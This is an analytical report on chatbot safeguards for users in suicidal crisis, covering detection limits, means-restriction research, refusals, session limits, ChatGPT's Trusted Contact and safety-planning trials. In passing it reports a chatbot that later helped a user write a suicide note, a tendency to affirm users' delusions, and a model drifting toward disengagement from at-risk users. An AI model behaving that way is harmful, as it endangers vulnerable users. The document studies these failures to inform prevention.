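Sending the conversation to a more careful model easily passes this test, since users who are not in crisis may notice only a slower or more cautious reply. Asking a user directly whether they are thinking about suicide probably passes too. Many false alarms will involve people who are grieving or depressed but not in danger, and some of them may welcome the question. Crisis referrals also do little harm to users who don't need them, but people learn to ignore them if they see them too often.

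An alert sent to a parent or partner by mistake could reveal a private conversation, frighten them, and teach the user not to confide in the chatbot again. If the first detector checked 900 million people a week, it would raise about 9 million false alarms. Even at a specificity of 99.99%, there would be about 90,000, which is one reason to have a person review each case before alerting anyone else. Nelson and colleagues likewise conclude that filters like theirs can't work fully autonomously where crises are rare.

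So a company should use different thresholds for different responses, such as a low one for changing how the chatbot replies and a much higher one for involving someone else. Some people in crisis would then get only the milder response, but that is better than getting none, as they would under a single high threshold.

### Who is likely to be missed

Average error rates can hide groups for whom detection works much worse, most clearly people who write indirectly. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models and found that they recognised 37% of explicit crisis signals on average, but only 14% of masked ones. Detection can also fail when people use a private language. One user of the app Ash had explained a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, but the app's safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in that code.

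How people express distress also depends on who they are. Peart and colleagues point out that depression in men can appear as less standard symptoms, and cite a US survey in which men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. They also cite research in South India that describes bodily complaints as an important way for women to communicate distress. A detector that looks mainly for sadness and hopelessness could miss both. Recognising risk can also require cultural knowledge. In a set of simulated conversations where the clue to suicide risk depended on such knowledge, GPT-5 mentioned the risk in 42% of its responses, and the older GPT-4o mini in 6%.

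Speakers of languages other than English may be at a further disadvantage, but it is hard to say how large, because Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues, and Peart and colleagues tested only English. Nelson and colleagues point out that language models often work well across languages. Slang and understatement may still not carry over, so a company can't assume that a specificity measured on American text messages applies to a teenager writing in Polish. Adolescents are a separate gap, because the data that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used represent adults.

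People who talk to a chatbot instead of typing may not get a safeguard even when detection works. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that the Trusted Contact feature was not available in ChatGPT's voice mode, though OpenAI said it was working on this. Speech should in principle make a crisis easier to recognise, since a person may be crying or slurring their words, but a detector that uses only a transcript misses these signs.

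Users who give no sign of being in crisis are the hardest to detect, and even trained staff who can see patients and ask them questions miss many people. Peart and colleagues cite a report that includes 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Software that has only a user's messages is unlikely to do much better, so some safeguards have to protect users who haven't been flagged.

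## Safeguards that do not need the user's cooperation

A safeguard that applies to everyone can protect people whom no detector has flagged. The best evidence for this comes from outside software, from means restriction, which makes it physically harder to attempt suicide, for example by putting up a barrier at a dangerous site or taking a dangerous product off sale. Means restriction protects people even if they have told nobody how they feel and don't know that it exists.

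### What barriers and bans achieve

*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of public places where many people had died by suicide. After authorities restricted access to these places and took no other measure, suicides there fell by 91% (95% confidence interval 79% to 96%).

The true effect is probably a little smaller. When Too and colleagues adjusted for population size, which they could do for only four studies, the estimated fall was 82%. Authorities also tend to act after a run of deaths, and some of those runs would have ended anyway. But chance is unlikely to explain an 80% fall across so many sites.

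Helpline signs at the same kinds of places are the nearest equivalent to a crisis referral. Too and colleagues found only one study of measures that encourage people to seek help without also restricting access, so they could not estimate how well such measures work. The evidence for barriers is strong, but it doesn't show that signs fail.

In 2011 and 2012, South Korea banned several highly toxic products that people had often used in suicide, although suicide prevention was not the main reason. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that deaths involving this group of products fell from an average of 244 a month before the ban to 81 afterwards, a drop of 67%. Such deaths were already becoming less common, so the researchers also projected the earlier trend forward. Compared with that projection, the ban prevented about 48% of the deaths, or roughly 10,800 over 12 years.

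That estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from a 5% increase to a 72% reduction. A second study of the ban, in *BMJ Global Health* (2026), used a different model and also found a large effect, an estimated 8,353 fewer deaths by the end of 2019.

A restriction can also be milder than a ban. In 1998 the UK limited how much of one widely sold product a pack could contain, while still letting people buy enough for ordinary use. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), who reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on dangerous substances, report a 43% reduction in suicides involving that product. However, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of 20 reviews, describe the effect on deaths as mixed, though hospital admissions fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, mostly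 because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or listed the studies they left out.

### Whether people switch to another method

The usual objection to means restriction is that a determined person will use another place or method. An earlier meta-analysis of barriers seemed to support this. Steeg and colleagues report that it found deaths fell by 86% at the protected sites but rose by 44% at sites nearby.

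Too and colleagues, some of whom worked on that earlier analysis, included more studies and found almost no change in deaths at nearby sites of the same type (1% fewer, with an interval from 28% fewer to 38% more). They attribute the earlier result mainly to one study in Toronto. Its researchers later followed the city for longer and found no lasting increase elsewhere. Deaths at other types of site were 19% higher after the barriers went up, but this could be due to chance.

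Too and colleagues found no detectable change in the total number of suicides, but this is weak evidence that people switched to other methods. Deaths by the same method fell by 23% across the wider area, and in some of the places studied that method accounted for only about 5% of all suicides. Even if nobody switched, the total there would fall by only about 1% (0.23 × 0.05), which is far too little for these studies to detect.

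The South Korean totals are harder to explain. The country averaged 1,120 suicides a month before the ban and 1,121 afterwards, so deaths by other methods rose by about 164 a month, almost exactly as much as deaths involving the banned products fell. Kim and colleagues don't think that people switched methods, because one of the methods that became more common began rising in August 2008, three years before the ban, and mostly among a different group of people. The early figures reported by Lim and colleagues support this view. South Korea's overall suicide rate fell by 13% between 2011 and 2013, and the rate for other methods also fell, when it should have risen if people had simply switched. But suicides had been unusually common just before the ban, so some of that fall may have happened without it.

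Switching to another method does seem to happen in some cases. Steeg and colleagues cite findings from 13 countries where suppliers made a common household hazard much less toxic. Deaths by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Lim and colleagues report that overall suicide rates then fell by 33% in England and Wales but rose by 31% in the Netherlands.

Even the Dutch figures don't show that everyone switched methods. Deaths from the household hazard fell by 13.6 per million people between 1962 and 1973, while deaths by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone protected from the hazard had died another way, that would explain only 40% of the rise. Something else was also pushing suicide rates up, so the effect of switching can't be isolated. Probably some people switch and many don't, in proportions that depend on the place and the method.

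### Why delay can save a life

Means restriction works largely by delaying people. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (2011) explains that an obstacle can postpone an attempt until the period of highest risk has passed, and that people who switch to a less lethal method are more likely to survive. A short delay can be enough, because the acute period of risk often lasts only minutes or hours, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Duration of Suicidal Crises*. The benefit usually lasts, since nine out of ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, according to the same school's *Means Matter*.

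A barrier suits someone with impaired judgement very well because it has the same effect on a person who can't concentrate, thinks help is for other people or has decided not to call anyone. There is no message to notice, believe or act on, so none of the C-HIP stages matters. A barrier also works in the ten minutes that many of the Innsbruck patients had.

The argument for delay is weaker for people who plan for a long time, since an hour's delay may seem useless against a year-old plan. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* points out that people who die by suicide often think about it for weeks, months or years first, and that impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal.

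But a long-standing plan can still depend on circumstances. Marsh, Marzano and colleagues (2021) interviewed 34 people who had attempted or seriously considered suicide for *First-person accounts of the processes and planning involved in a suicide attempt*. Participants described plans that depended on several conditions, including whether anyone might interrupt them, and said they kept reassessing these plans up to the last moment. If one condition changes, the plan may not go ahead that day. The study could only interview living people, so it may have missed those with more fixed plans.

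### Where the comparison with a chatbot breaks down

The closest a chatbot company can come to a barrier is to withhold information that would help someone harm themselves. This is a weaker measure because information is much easier to replace than a place or a product. Too and colleagues cite Australian research in which more than 70% of people who died at frequently used sites lived over 5 kilometres away, which suggests that the particular site mattered to them. Few people are likely to feel that way about one chatbot's answer, and they may find another source within seconds. South Korea's ban covered the whole country, whereas a company that withholds information on its own leaves it available elsewhere.

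A barrier is also always present, whereas a model's refusals vary with the question and with how people access the model. Cantor and colleagues found this variation when they compared programming interfaces with consumer websites.

Officials can count the deaths at a site before and after they build a barrier, but nobody keeps such a count for chatbot answers. The studies of barriers and bans therefore give reason to think that withholding answers could help, but they don't show how much.

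The comparison may, in one respect, understate what a chatbot company can achieve. A web page gives everyone the same facts, whereas a chatbot can also adapt its answer to one person's situation, address their doubts and encourage them, and a company can withhold all of this. It has good reason to do so even when the user could find the help elsewhere, just as a shopkeeper shouldn't sell something dangerous to a customer who is visibly in crisis, even if the shop next door would.

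Unlike a chatbot, a barrier also can't make anyone feel rejected. A chatbot's refusal comes in the middle of a conversation, sometimes just after the user has told it something they have never told anyone else.

### Changing what the chatbot says

Companies can change either what the chatbot says or how long the user can keep talking to it. The table lists the main options with typical triggers, though a company could choose other triggers.

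| Measure | What triggers it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding harmful detail | A request for the detail, from anyone | The answer leaves it out |
| Switching to a more careful model or style | Signs of acute distress | A different model replies, or the same one under stricter instructions |
| Refusing to affirm delusions or plans | A user presents either one for agreement or help | The reply doesn't agree or assist |
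| Suggested break | Long use | A message appears |
| Enforced break | Long use or signs of risk | The chat pauses for a set time |
| Session limit | A set number of hours or messages | The chat stops until the next day |
| Ending the conversation | Serious risk or repeated dangerous requests | That conversation closes for good |

Most of the evidence on these measures is process data, which records what the product did. Outcome data would show what happened to the user afterwards, such as whether they were safe the next day. Without it, a company may not know whether it has protected anyone, even if its process data is excellent.

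A company can withhold harmful detail without recognising that a user is in crisis, because it can refuse the same request from everybody. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, moves towards a safer response and shows local crisis resources. The page gives no figures on how often this works or what users do next. Cantor and colleagues' process data for consumer websites suggest that refusals there are usual but not completely reliable.

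Refusing everyone burdens users who have a legitimate reason to ask, such as nurses and novelists. The burden is small if the company withholds only the dangerous detail, just as the UK's limit on painkiller pack sizes leaves ordinary use mostly intact. A novelist can write a convincing scene without instructions that would work in real life, and a worried parent needs to know the warning signs, which a chatbot can safely explain. If the company blocks the whole subject of suicide instead, the chatbot can't help the parent or a suicidal user who wants to talk.

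When a system detects a crisis, it can switch to a more careful model out of the user's sight, as OpenAI began doing in 2025. The company says its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently, which is a reason to expect better replies but not evidence that users are safer. The switch won't happen if the detector misses the crisis. Even when it does happen, a user who has been talking to a warm, familiar character may suddenly get replies in a different voice, and changes like this have distressed some Replika users. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the tone and changing only what the model is willing to do.

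Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so one safeguard is for the model to refuse to affirm a delusion or a suicide plan. This requires it to separate what the user feels from what the user believes. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the walls, the model can acknowledge that this sounds frightening without agreeing that it is happening. If a user describes a suicide plan, the model can acknowledge how much pain they are in without agreeing that death is the answer or helping them prepare for it.

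A person who says that someone is following them may be psychotic or may have a violent former partner, and the conversation doesn't always show which. Treating a real threat as a symptom could be dangerous, so the model should avoid settling the question and ask about the person's immediate safety, which matters in both cases.

A model that refuses to affirm also has to keep refusing. ChatGPT at first refused to help Sophie Rottenberg with a suicide note but later helped her. Transluce's tests suggest that newer models are still too willing to help with such notes, though these tests also measured models' responses to simulated users rather than outcomes for real ones.

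### Breaks, limits and endings

A suggested break is an informational safeguard. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use in some situations, to promote healthy habits. The suggestion works only if the user notices it, agrees with it and closes the app, and someone who sees it often will probably stop noticing it. OpenAI's description gives no figures on how many people take the break.

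An enforced break doesn't require the user's agreement. Like a barrier that blocks access to a means of suicide, it imposes a delay, but it delays a conversation. Whether it helps depends on how that conversation is affecting the user.

An enforced break of several hours could help a user in a manic episode who has been typing for nine hours without having slept, while the chatbot agreed with every new idea. The conversation is probably part of the problem, and the break could interrupt it and perhaps let the user rest. But if a user has just written that they want to die and is waiting for an answer, the same break would leave them alone at the worst time. A timer can't distinguish between these two users, so an enforced break needs an exception for suicidal risk, and that exception depends on the system detecting the risk. No outcome data support any of this, and the example of the manic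 user only illustrates what could plausibly happen.

Session limits have a somewhat better rationale, because Peart and colleagues found that models often miss signs of distress that build up over a long conversation. A limit would keep more conversations short, but the model could also lose information it needs, since a new conversation may start with no record of the earlier signs. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry short notes about serious risk from one conversation to another, could partly solve this.

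A three-hour session limit also does nothing when a crisis begins in the first five minutes. Someone who reaches the limit can open a different chatbot, possibly one with weaker safeguards, and such switching is much easier than any that the means restriction studies examined. Session limits therefore make more sense as protection against overuse, especially by children, than in an acute crisis.

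Ending the conversation is the most drastic of these measures. Adam Raine's parents argue that OpenAI should have stopped dangerous conversations with their son. Its advantage is that the model can't give any more harmful help in that conversation. If a model has started to encourage a user, stopping it immediately is clearly better than letting it continue.

If the model is behaving well, ending the conversation protects the user from very little. It can isolate them and teach them not to mention suicide next time, and false alarms would also cut off people who were never in danger. A company that detects a failing model should usually replace the model and keep the conversation open.

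### How OLMo-2-32b responded as risk increased

A chatbot can withdraw from a user without refusing a request or ending the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues looked for this behavior in OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025.

The researchers recruited 43 US mental health clinicians and trainees, most of whom had treated a suicidal client within the past year. They wrote a statement about each of seven known risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a stressful life event or an earlier attempt, and arranged the statements in random order for five fictional clients. Each participant played several of these clients, putting the statements into their own words and sending them to the model one at a time, so each message added one risk factor.

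After every reply, the participant recorded whether it did each of five things that clinicians would expect:

- recognise the specific risk
- express empathy or concern
- encourage the user to seek support
- name a specific service
- invite the user to keep talking about the problem

The participants rated 829 replies. Nearly all expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, and 41% named a specific service. Only 14% invited the user to say more.

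The model also became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as the conversation went on. Judd and colleagues estimated that an invitation was only 16% as likely after seven messages as after the first. For a user who disclosed past self-injury, the chance fell from about 5% to 0.8%. A failure to recognize risk does not explain this drop, because the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk over the same messages. The odds of acknowledgment rose by 62% about every two messages, or roughly fourfold between the first message and the seventh. The model also remained sympathetic and continued to recommend help.

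Many safety tests would score these replies well because they contain kind words, a referral, and no harmful information. But a person who has just described an earlier suicide attempt could read them as a polite way of ending the conversation. Judd and colleagues argue that users may take such replies as dismissal or abandonment and become less willing to seek help.

Every message in the study added a risk factor, so the conversation grew longer and more worrying at the same time. The study had no comparison in which users sent seven harmless messages, so it cannot show whether the model issued fewer invitations because of the risk or because the conversation was long. The effect on a suicidal user would be the same either way, but the two causes might need different remedies.

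"Withdrawal" is also a strong word for what the clinicians recorded, because the model answered every message and a user could always write another without an invitation. No suicidal person took part, so the study can't show how such replies make people feel. It covers five scripted sequences and one model, roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to the leading chatbots of late 2026. The study is more useful for identifying a problem to check for than for estimating how common it is.

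### Declining the request and staying in the conversation

A refusal would probably feel more like abandonment than the replies in that study did, because it also denies the user what they asked for. A company can avoid much of that feeling by having the model refuse only the harmful part of a request and keep talking about everything else.

Suppose a user asks for help with a farewell letter. The model could briefly decline, giving concern for the user as its reason, then ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide and what has happened today. If the user answers, the model can respond to what they said, suggest a crisis service, explain what happens when someone contacts it, and keep talking whether or not the user agrees to try it. If the user asks for the letter again, the model declines again without lecturing or ending the conversation.

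Judd and colleagues cite clinical research that supports this approach. Asking people about suicide does not appear to give them suicidal thoughts, and it may reduce existing ones. A meta-analysis covering almost 50 years of trials also found that treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. This research covered care given by people, so expecting the same results from a chatbot is an extrapolation. But the findings do counter a common reason for avoiding the subject, the fear that a direct question will make matters worse.

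OpenAI's description of ChatGPT is compatible with this approach, since it includes safer responses and calming a conversation down as well as refusing. The description doesn't cover how often the model continues the conversation after a refusal, or whether users stay. OpenAI's other 2026 results are similarly limited because they measure how safe the replies were, not what happened to the people who read them.

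Staying in the conversation isn't right for every crisis. If a user has delusions, discussing them at length may strengthen them, even if the model carefully avoids agreeing. The model should then stay in contact but move the conversation towards things like sleep, safety and who else is at home. Staying is also risky if the model's judgement gets worse over a long conversation, because every extra message is another chance for it to give in. A company that keeps the conversation open therefore has to make sure the model continues to refuse when it should.

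The remaining risk is that the approach works so well that a person talks to no one but the chatbot, because it never judges, tires or leaves.

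## Bringing in another person

A chatbot can keep a user in crisis talking, but another person can sit with them, take them to a doctor or move something dangerous out of the house. That person can also make judgements the user may be unable to make for an hour or a night, such as that help is worth trying.

### From a phone number to a knock at the door

The table lists the ways a product can involve someone else, starting with the one that asks most of the user.

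| Measure | What the user has to do in the crisis | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A number to call | Notice it, dial, wait and start talking | Almost nothing |
| A one-tap connection | Tap, then talk or type | Almost nothing |
| A live hand-off | Agree, then carry on talking or typing | Some privacy |
| An alert to a chosen contact or a parent | Nothing, if the alert is already set up | Control over whether that person finds out |
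| A call to emergency services | Nothing | Control over who comes and what they do |

With a one-tap connection, the user doesn't have to dial but still has to decide to seek help and start a conversation with a stranger. In a live hand-off, the chatbot asks whether it may bring in a counsellor, makes the connection itself and stays until the counsellor replies. With the user's permission, it can also pass on a short summary, so that someone who has just managed to say that they want to die doesn't have to explain everything again. A live hand-off needs enough counsellors to respond promptly, because a user left waiting in a queue is little better off than one given a phone number.

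The health system for US veterans does something similar without AI. According to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*, when a suicidal veteran goes home from an emergency department, staff phone them regularly until they are in mental health care. Staff can try again if the veteran misses a call, whereas a phone number on a chatbot's screen only helps if the user dials it.

The last two measures in the table work even if the user does nothing, so they could protect someone who has stopped looking for help, but they also take the most away from the user.

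### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI first built alerts for parents, who can link their account to a teenager's and get a notification when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. In May 2026, the company introduced Trusted Contact, a similar feature for adults. The table follows an alert from start to finish, using OpenAI's announcement and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. Most of the failures in the last column are inferences from how the feature works.

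| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | An adult names one other adult in the settings | The user hasn't heard of it, has nobody to name or uses a work or university account |
| Acceptance | The contact accepts within a week | The contact declines or overlooks the invitation |
| Detection | Automated monitoring flags a serious safety concern | The user only hints at it, or doesn't mention it |
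| Notice | ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation | The user ignores the suggestion or stops writing |
| Review | Trained people look at the exchange, ideally within an hour | They misjudge it or take too long |
| Alert | The contact gets a short message without a transcript | The contact is asleep or doesn't check their messages |
| Response | The contact checks in | The contact can't reach the user, or believes them when they say they are fine |

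Alerting a contact can only help users who have set one up. If one in ten users at risk has a contact, the alerts would do nothing for the other nine, even with perfect detection and instant review.

The review may be too slow for the shortest crises. OpenAI's one-hour figure is a target, not a measured time, and the contact then has to see the alert and respond. An alert sent after 50 minutes would come too late for at least half of the people in the Indian study of suicide attempts. It could still help someone whose crisis lasts hours or comes and goes over several days.

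Reviewing quickly takes a lot of staff. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had a trusted contact, and 0.15% of those 9 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That would be 13,500 people a week, or about 80 an hour. If each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need 13 or 14 reviewers on duty day and night, before counting false alarms. The company may flag only the most serious conversations, which would reduce the work. But if the "small team" it describes doesn't grow with the number of users, it will be hard to finish reviews within an hour.

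A contact who gets the alert learns that suicide came up "in a potentially concerning way", but not when, how or why. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells them to find a private moment, ask plainly about suicide, and avoid guilt or judgement. If they can't reach the user, they should try another way or ask someone else the user trusts. If the user has a plan or can't stay safe, they should call emergency services. The advice is sensible, but a frightened friend may not read it until the alert arrives, and the alert doesn't say whether the user has a plan.

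Even so, a contact can learn something from a vague alert that the user wouldn't tell them. Such an alert might have given Sophie Rottenberg's parents, who had believed her reassurances, a reason to ask again. But she kept so much from other people that she might never have named a contact.

OpenAI says on its help page that Trusted Contact is "not an emergency service" and that users shouldn't rely on it alone.

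### Whether users know about it

In September 2026, NPR tried to find out how ChatGPT users are told about Trusted Contact. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never heard about the feature from ChatGPT. When a producer who had never used ChatGPT then created an account on her phone, the app asked her to pick a voice but didn't mention Trusted Contact.

When the reporter asked about the feature in voice mode, which didn't yet have it, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of a different app. It acknowledged the feature only after she insisted. OpenAI said that adoption had been "good" but gave no numbers.

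This was a handful of people, so it can't show how many ChatGPT users have seen an invitation. It does show that a new user could complete sign-up in September without learning that the feature existed. OpenAI also told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when it detects that a user is suicidal. That is better than never suggesting it, but the user then has to choose someone, enter their details and wait for them to accept when doing so is hardest.

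The specialists NPR spoke to saw some value in the feature and disagreed mainly about whom it would reach. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins said it would be ideal to offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention organisation Now Matters Now, tried the set-up and found it simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. She and her colleagues had also held focus groups with people from their peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Participants wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

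Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. She wasn't sure a chatbot could get someone past that belief, or replace a clinician trained to help a patient work out whom to name. She still thought the feature could be another route to human support.

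Both views are plausible because they describe different people. Whiteside's participants had already told others about their suicidal thoughts and knew that telling someone could help. A person who has never told anyone doesn't have that experience, and may be the one an alert would help most.

### Deciding in advance

A person's capacity to make decisions can change from one hour to the next, so it makes sense to make some decisions before a crisis. An advance decision can be binding, so that something happens whatever the person wants at the time, or it can offer help that the person is free to ignore, such as a note. Trusted Contact does some of both, since alerts are sent without waiting for the user's permission, but the user can remove the contact at any time.

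A more binding version would protect people who change their minds during a crisis. But it would also trap anyone whose contact had become unsafe, so OpenAI's looser version is probably better.

The best-studied way of planning ahead for a crisis is the Safety Planning Intervention, developed by Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. A clinician and a patient write a short, prioritized list in the patient's own words. It usually covers warning signs, things the patient can do alone, people and places that offer distraction, people and services to ask for help, and ways to keep dangerous items out of reach. The plan isn't binding, but it saves the patient from having to think of options when thinking is hardest. Most of the later steps involve other people.

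### What the trials of safety planning found

The main study took place in nine hospital emergency departments for US veterans. Five offered patients a safety plan and at least two follow-up phone calls, and four gave their usual care. All the patients had come in with a suicide-related concern but didn't need to stay in hospital. Over the next six months, 36 of the 1,186 patients with a plan (3.0%) showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 24 of the 454 others (5.3%; odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). About one fewer person showed suicidal behaviour for every 44 who got the plan and the calls. Patients with a plan also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

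*Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* says this result, from Stanley and colleagues, led the veterans' health system to adopt the programme nationally. The study was not randomised, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomised trial. It compared different hospitals, whose patients or care may have differed, and it can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the phone calls.

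Nuij and colleagues later pooled six studies of similar interventions in adults, including this one, and estimated that the interventions reduced the risk of suicidal behaviour by 43%. In a 2022 letter, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, House called their conclusion "too sanguine". House pointed out that some of the studies didn't define suicidal behaviour clearly, and that only one explained how it had handled self-harm with an ambiguous motive. If clinicians decide which acts count as suicidal, their expectations can affect the result. In the *Authors’ reply*, Nuij and colleagues accepted that these issues were important but stood by their overall conclusions. Since four of the six studies were at high risk of bias, House's caution seems justified for the research available then.

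*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a later and stronger study, randomly assigned 800 people in two US jails to two groups. All had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. One group got a safety plan and follow-up calls in addition to the care both groups received. The results cover the 655 people who were released into the community.

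Over the following year, the group with a plan averaged 1.82 suicide events per person, 42% fewer than the other group's 3.11. An event could be an attempt, another suicidal act, a hospital stay or a death. Attempts alone were 55% lower in the group with a plan. Planning might have seemed hopeless for these participants, since 39% had experienced psychotic symptoms at some time and 85% had a recent problem with alcohol or drugs.

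But the plan didn't reduce the number of people who had any event. About 45% of those with a plan had none, compared with 47% of those without one. The difference came from people with many events: 3.5% of the group with a plan had ten or more, compared with 8.6% of the other group. Similarly, in *Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning and Skills Training for Veterans*, a trial of group safety planning with 207 veterans, participants had fewer actual attempts, but their first suicidal behaviour came no later.

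Two trials with the same pattern suggest that planning does more to prevent attempts during repeated crises than during a first crisis. People may need to use a plan, or see where it falls short, before it works well. That is a guess, because Weinstock and colleagues tested three explanations (more treatment, better problem-solving and a stronger sense of belonging) and none accounted for much of the effect.

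Broader research also supports staying in touch. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 randomised trials of measures ranging from short courses of therapy to phone calls and postcards. In the 23 trials whose results on further attempts could be pooled, people who received these measures had 28% lower odds of another attempt (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%).

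The results for young people are weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital. The studies had between 36 and 250 participants, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Parents helped with the plan in most of the research Albaum and colleagues reviewed, so the findings are relevant to parental alerts. In one trial, a family session that included safety planning raised the share of young people who got follow-up care from 76% to 92%, according to *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*. Bringing in a parent may therefore get more teenagers into care, but this doesn't show that it prevents attempts.

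### What an AI product could borrow

The timing would be the easiest part for an AI company to copy. It could ask every adult at sign-up whether they want to name a contact, as a doctor's surgery asks new patients for an emergency contact. Asking everyone avoids implying that anything is wrong with them, and someone who feels well can think properly about whom to choose. The company could ask again once or twice a year, which is rare enough that people might still read the message.

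A chatbot could also help a user write a safety plan and bring it back when they need it. "You wrote that your sister's kitchen is where you feel safest. Could you go there now?" is more personal than a hotline number, and the user has already agreed with it. *Effectiveness of a digital safety plan to prevent suicidal crisis* (Barrigon, 2026) gives a similar reason for putting plans into an app, which is that people can open them during a crisis in their daily lives. One study in the review *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* found that people who used their crisis plan more often, and recalled it better, had larger reductions in suicidal thoughts, though this may be partly because people who were recovering found it easier to use a plan.

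It would be a mistake to copy the written plan without the human support that came with it. In the studies by Stanley and by Weinstock, a clinician helped to write the plan and someone phoned afterwards. In another US programme, ED-SAFE, patients filled in a paper plan on their own, which is closer to what a chatbot could offer, but they and a family member then got supportive phone calls for a year. *ReachCare Mobile Apps for Patients Experiencing Suicidality in the Emergency Department* credits the whole programme with a 28% reduction in attempts, so that figure can't be attributed to the paper plan alone.

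The people in these studies also differ from most chatbot users. *Safety planning interventions to address suicidality in adults* reviewed 20 articles, of which seven covered veterans and four covered emergency department patients. A clinic or hospital typically already knew that these people were at risk. A chatbot user may have told no one else, so a company should treat a safety plan written with a chatbot as a promising extension of this research, not a proven treatment.

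### Privacy, false alerts and the wrong contact

Many people talk to ChatGPT because it feels private, and when Trusted Contact launched, NDTV reported that some might see an alert as a breach of that safe space. OpenAI responds that the feature is optional and that the contact never sees the conversation. However, the reviewers, who are also strangers to the user, do see it, and some users will find that more intrusive than the alert to their contact. OpenAI tells users when it flags a conversation for review under this feature, and its help page says that users who get no such notice are not having a conversation reviewed for an alert.

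The contact's privacy matters too, because OpenAI receives their name and email address from the user before they have agreed to anything. They can decline the invitation or withdraw later.

Human review can't prevent every false alert, because a reviewer may misread a dark joke or a song lyric. A mistaken alert is easier to put right if it only asks a friend to check in, since most friendships would survive an awkward conversation.

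The choice of contact is a more serious problem. An abusive partner could insist on being named, or a once reliable friend could become a danger after a break-up. The alert would then tell that person that the user is vulnerable. Letting users remove a contact at any time helps only if they remember to and feel free to do so. A company could reduce the risk by occasionally asking users in private whether the contact is still the right one. It could also allow more than one contact, which ChatGPT does not.

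Teenagers have less protection against an alert reaching the wrong person, because parental alerts go to whoever controls the linked account. If the crisis began with a parent's violence, or with fear of how a parent will react to the teenager's sexuality, an alert could make things worse. That is a good reason to let a young person name another adult as well, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Parental alerts are still worth keeping, since many parents would want to help and have no idea that anything is wrong.

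Having a contact agree in advance partly addresses the user's worry about being a burden. A contact who accepted the role before a crisis has already said they want to know, so the user doesn't have to decide during the crisis whether to bother them. But someone who already feels like a burden before the crisis may never send the invitation. That person might find a live hand-off to a counsellor easier to accept, because listening is the counsellor's job and the user owes them nothing.

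### People who stop talking

An alert depends on what the user writes, so it could fail if users respond by writing less. Clinicians faced this problem when they asked suicidal patients to sign no-suicide contracts, promising not to harm themselves and to seek help in a crisis. *Safety Planning*, a paper on patients leaving psychiatric hospital, reports that there is no evidence that these contracts reduce suicidal behaviour. They may even be dangerous, because patients can hide a wish to die for fear of disappointing the clinician. Safety plans, which patient and clinician write together, have largely replaced them.

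The comparison is imperfect because Trusted Contact doesn't ask anyone for a promise. But in both cases, being honest has a consequence the person may not want. Varadarajan's survey also suggests this reluctance, since the people with the most serious conditions were the least keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

Making the feature optional limits the damage if people understand how it works. Users who haven't named a contact have no alert to fear, but those who have only seen a headline about ChatGPT informing on people may not know that. A company should state plainly whom it will tell, what it will tell them and what it will keep private.

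Telling users before alerting their contact means losing some disclosures, but it gives them a reason to trust the product the next time. A secret alert could keep a user talking once, but after the contact turned up, the user and everyone they told would know what had happened.

### When to call emergency services

Some users will be in immediate danger and have no trusted contact, or have one who doesn't answer. Paramedics or police may then be the only people who can reach them in time. To send help, the company has to know where the user is, and an email address doesn't reveal that.

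A police visit can do harm. Officers may frighten someone who is already desperate, use force, or take them to hospital against their will in front of neighbours or children. Fear of this also puts people off seeking help, as many of the reluctant users in the Koko trial reported.

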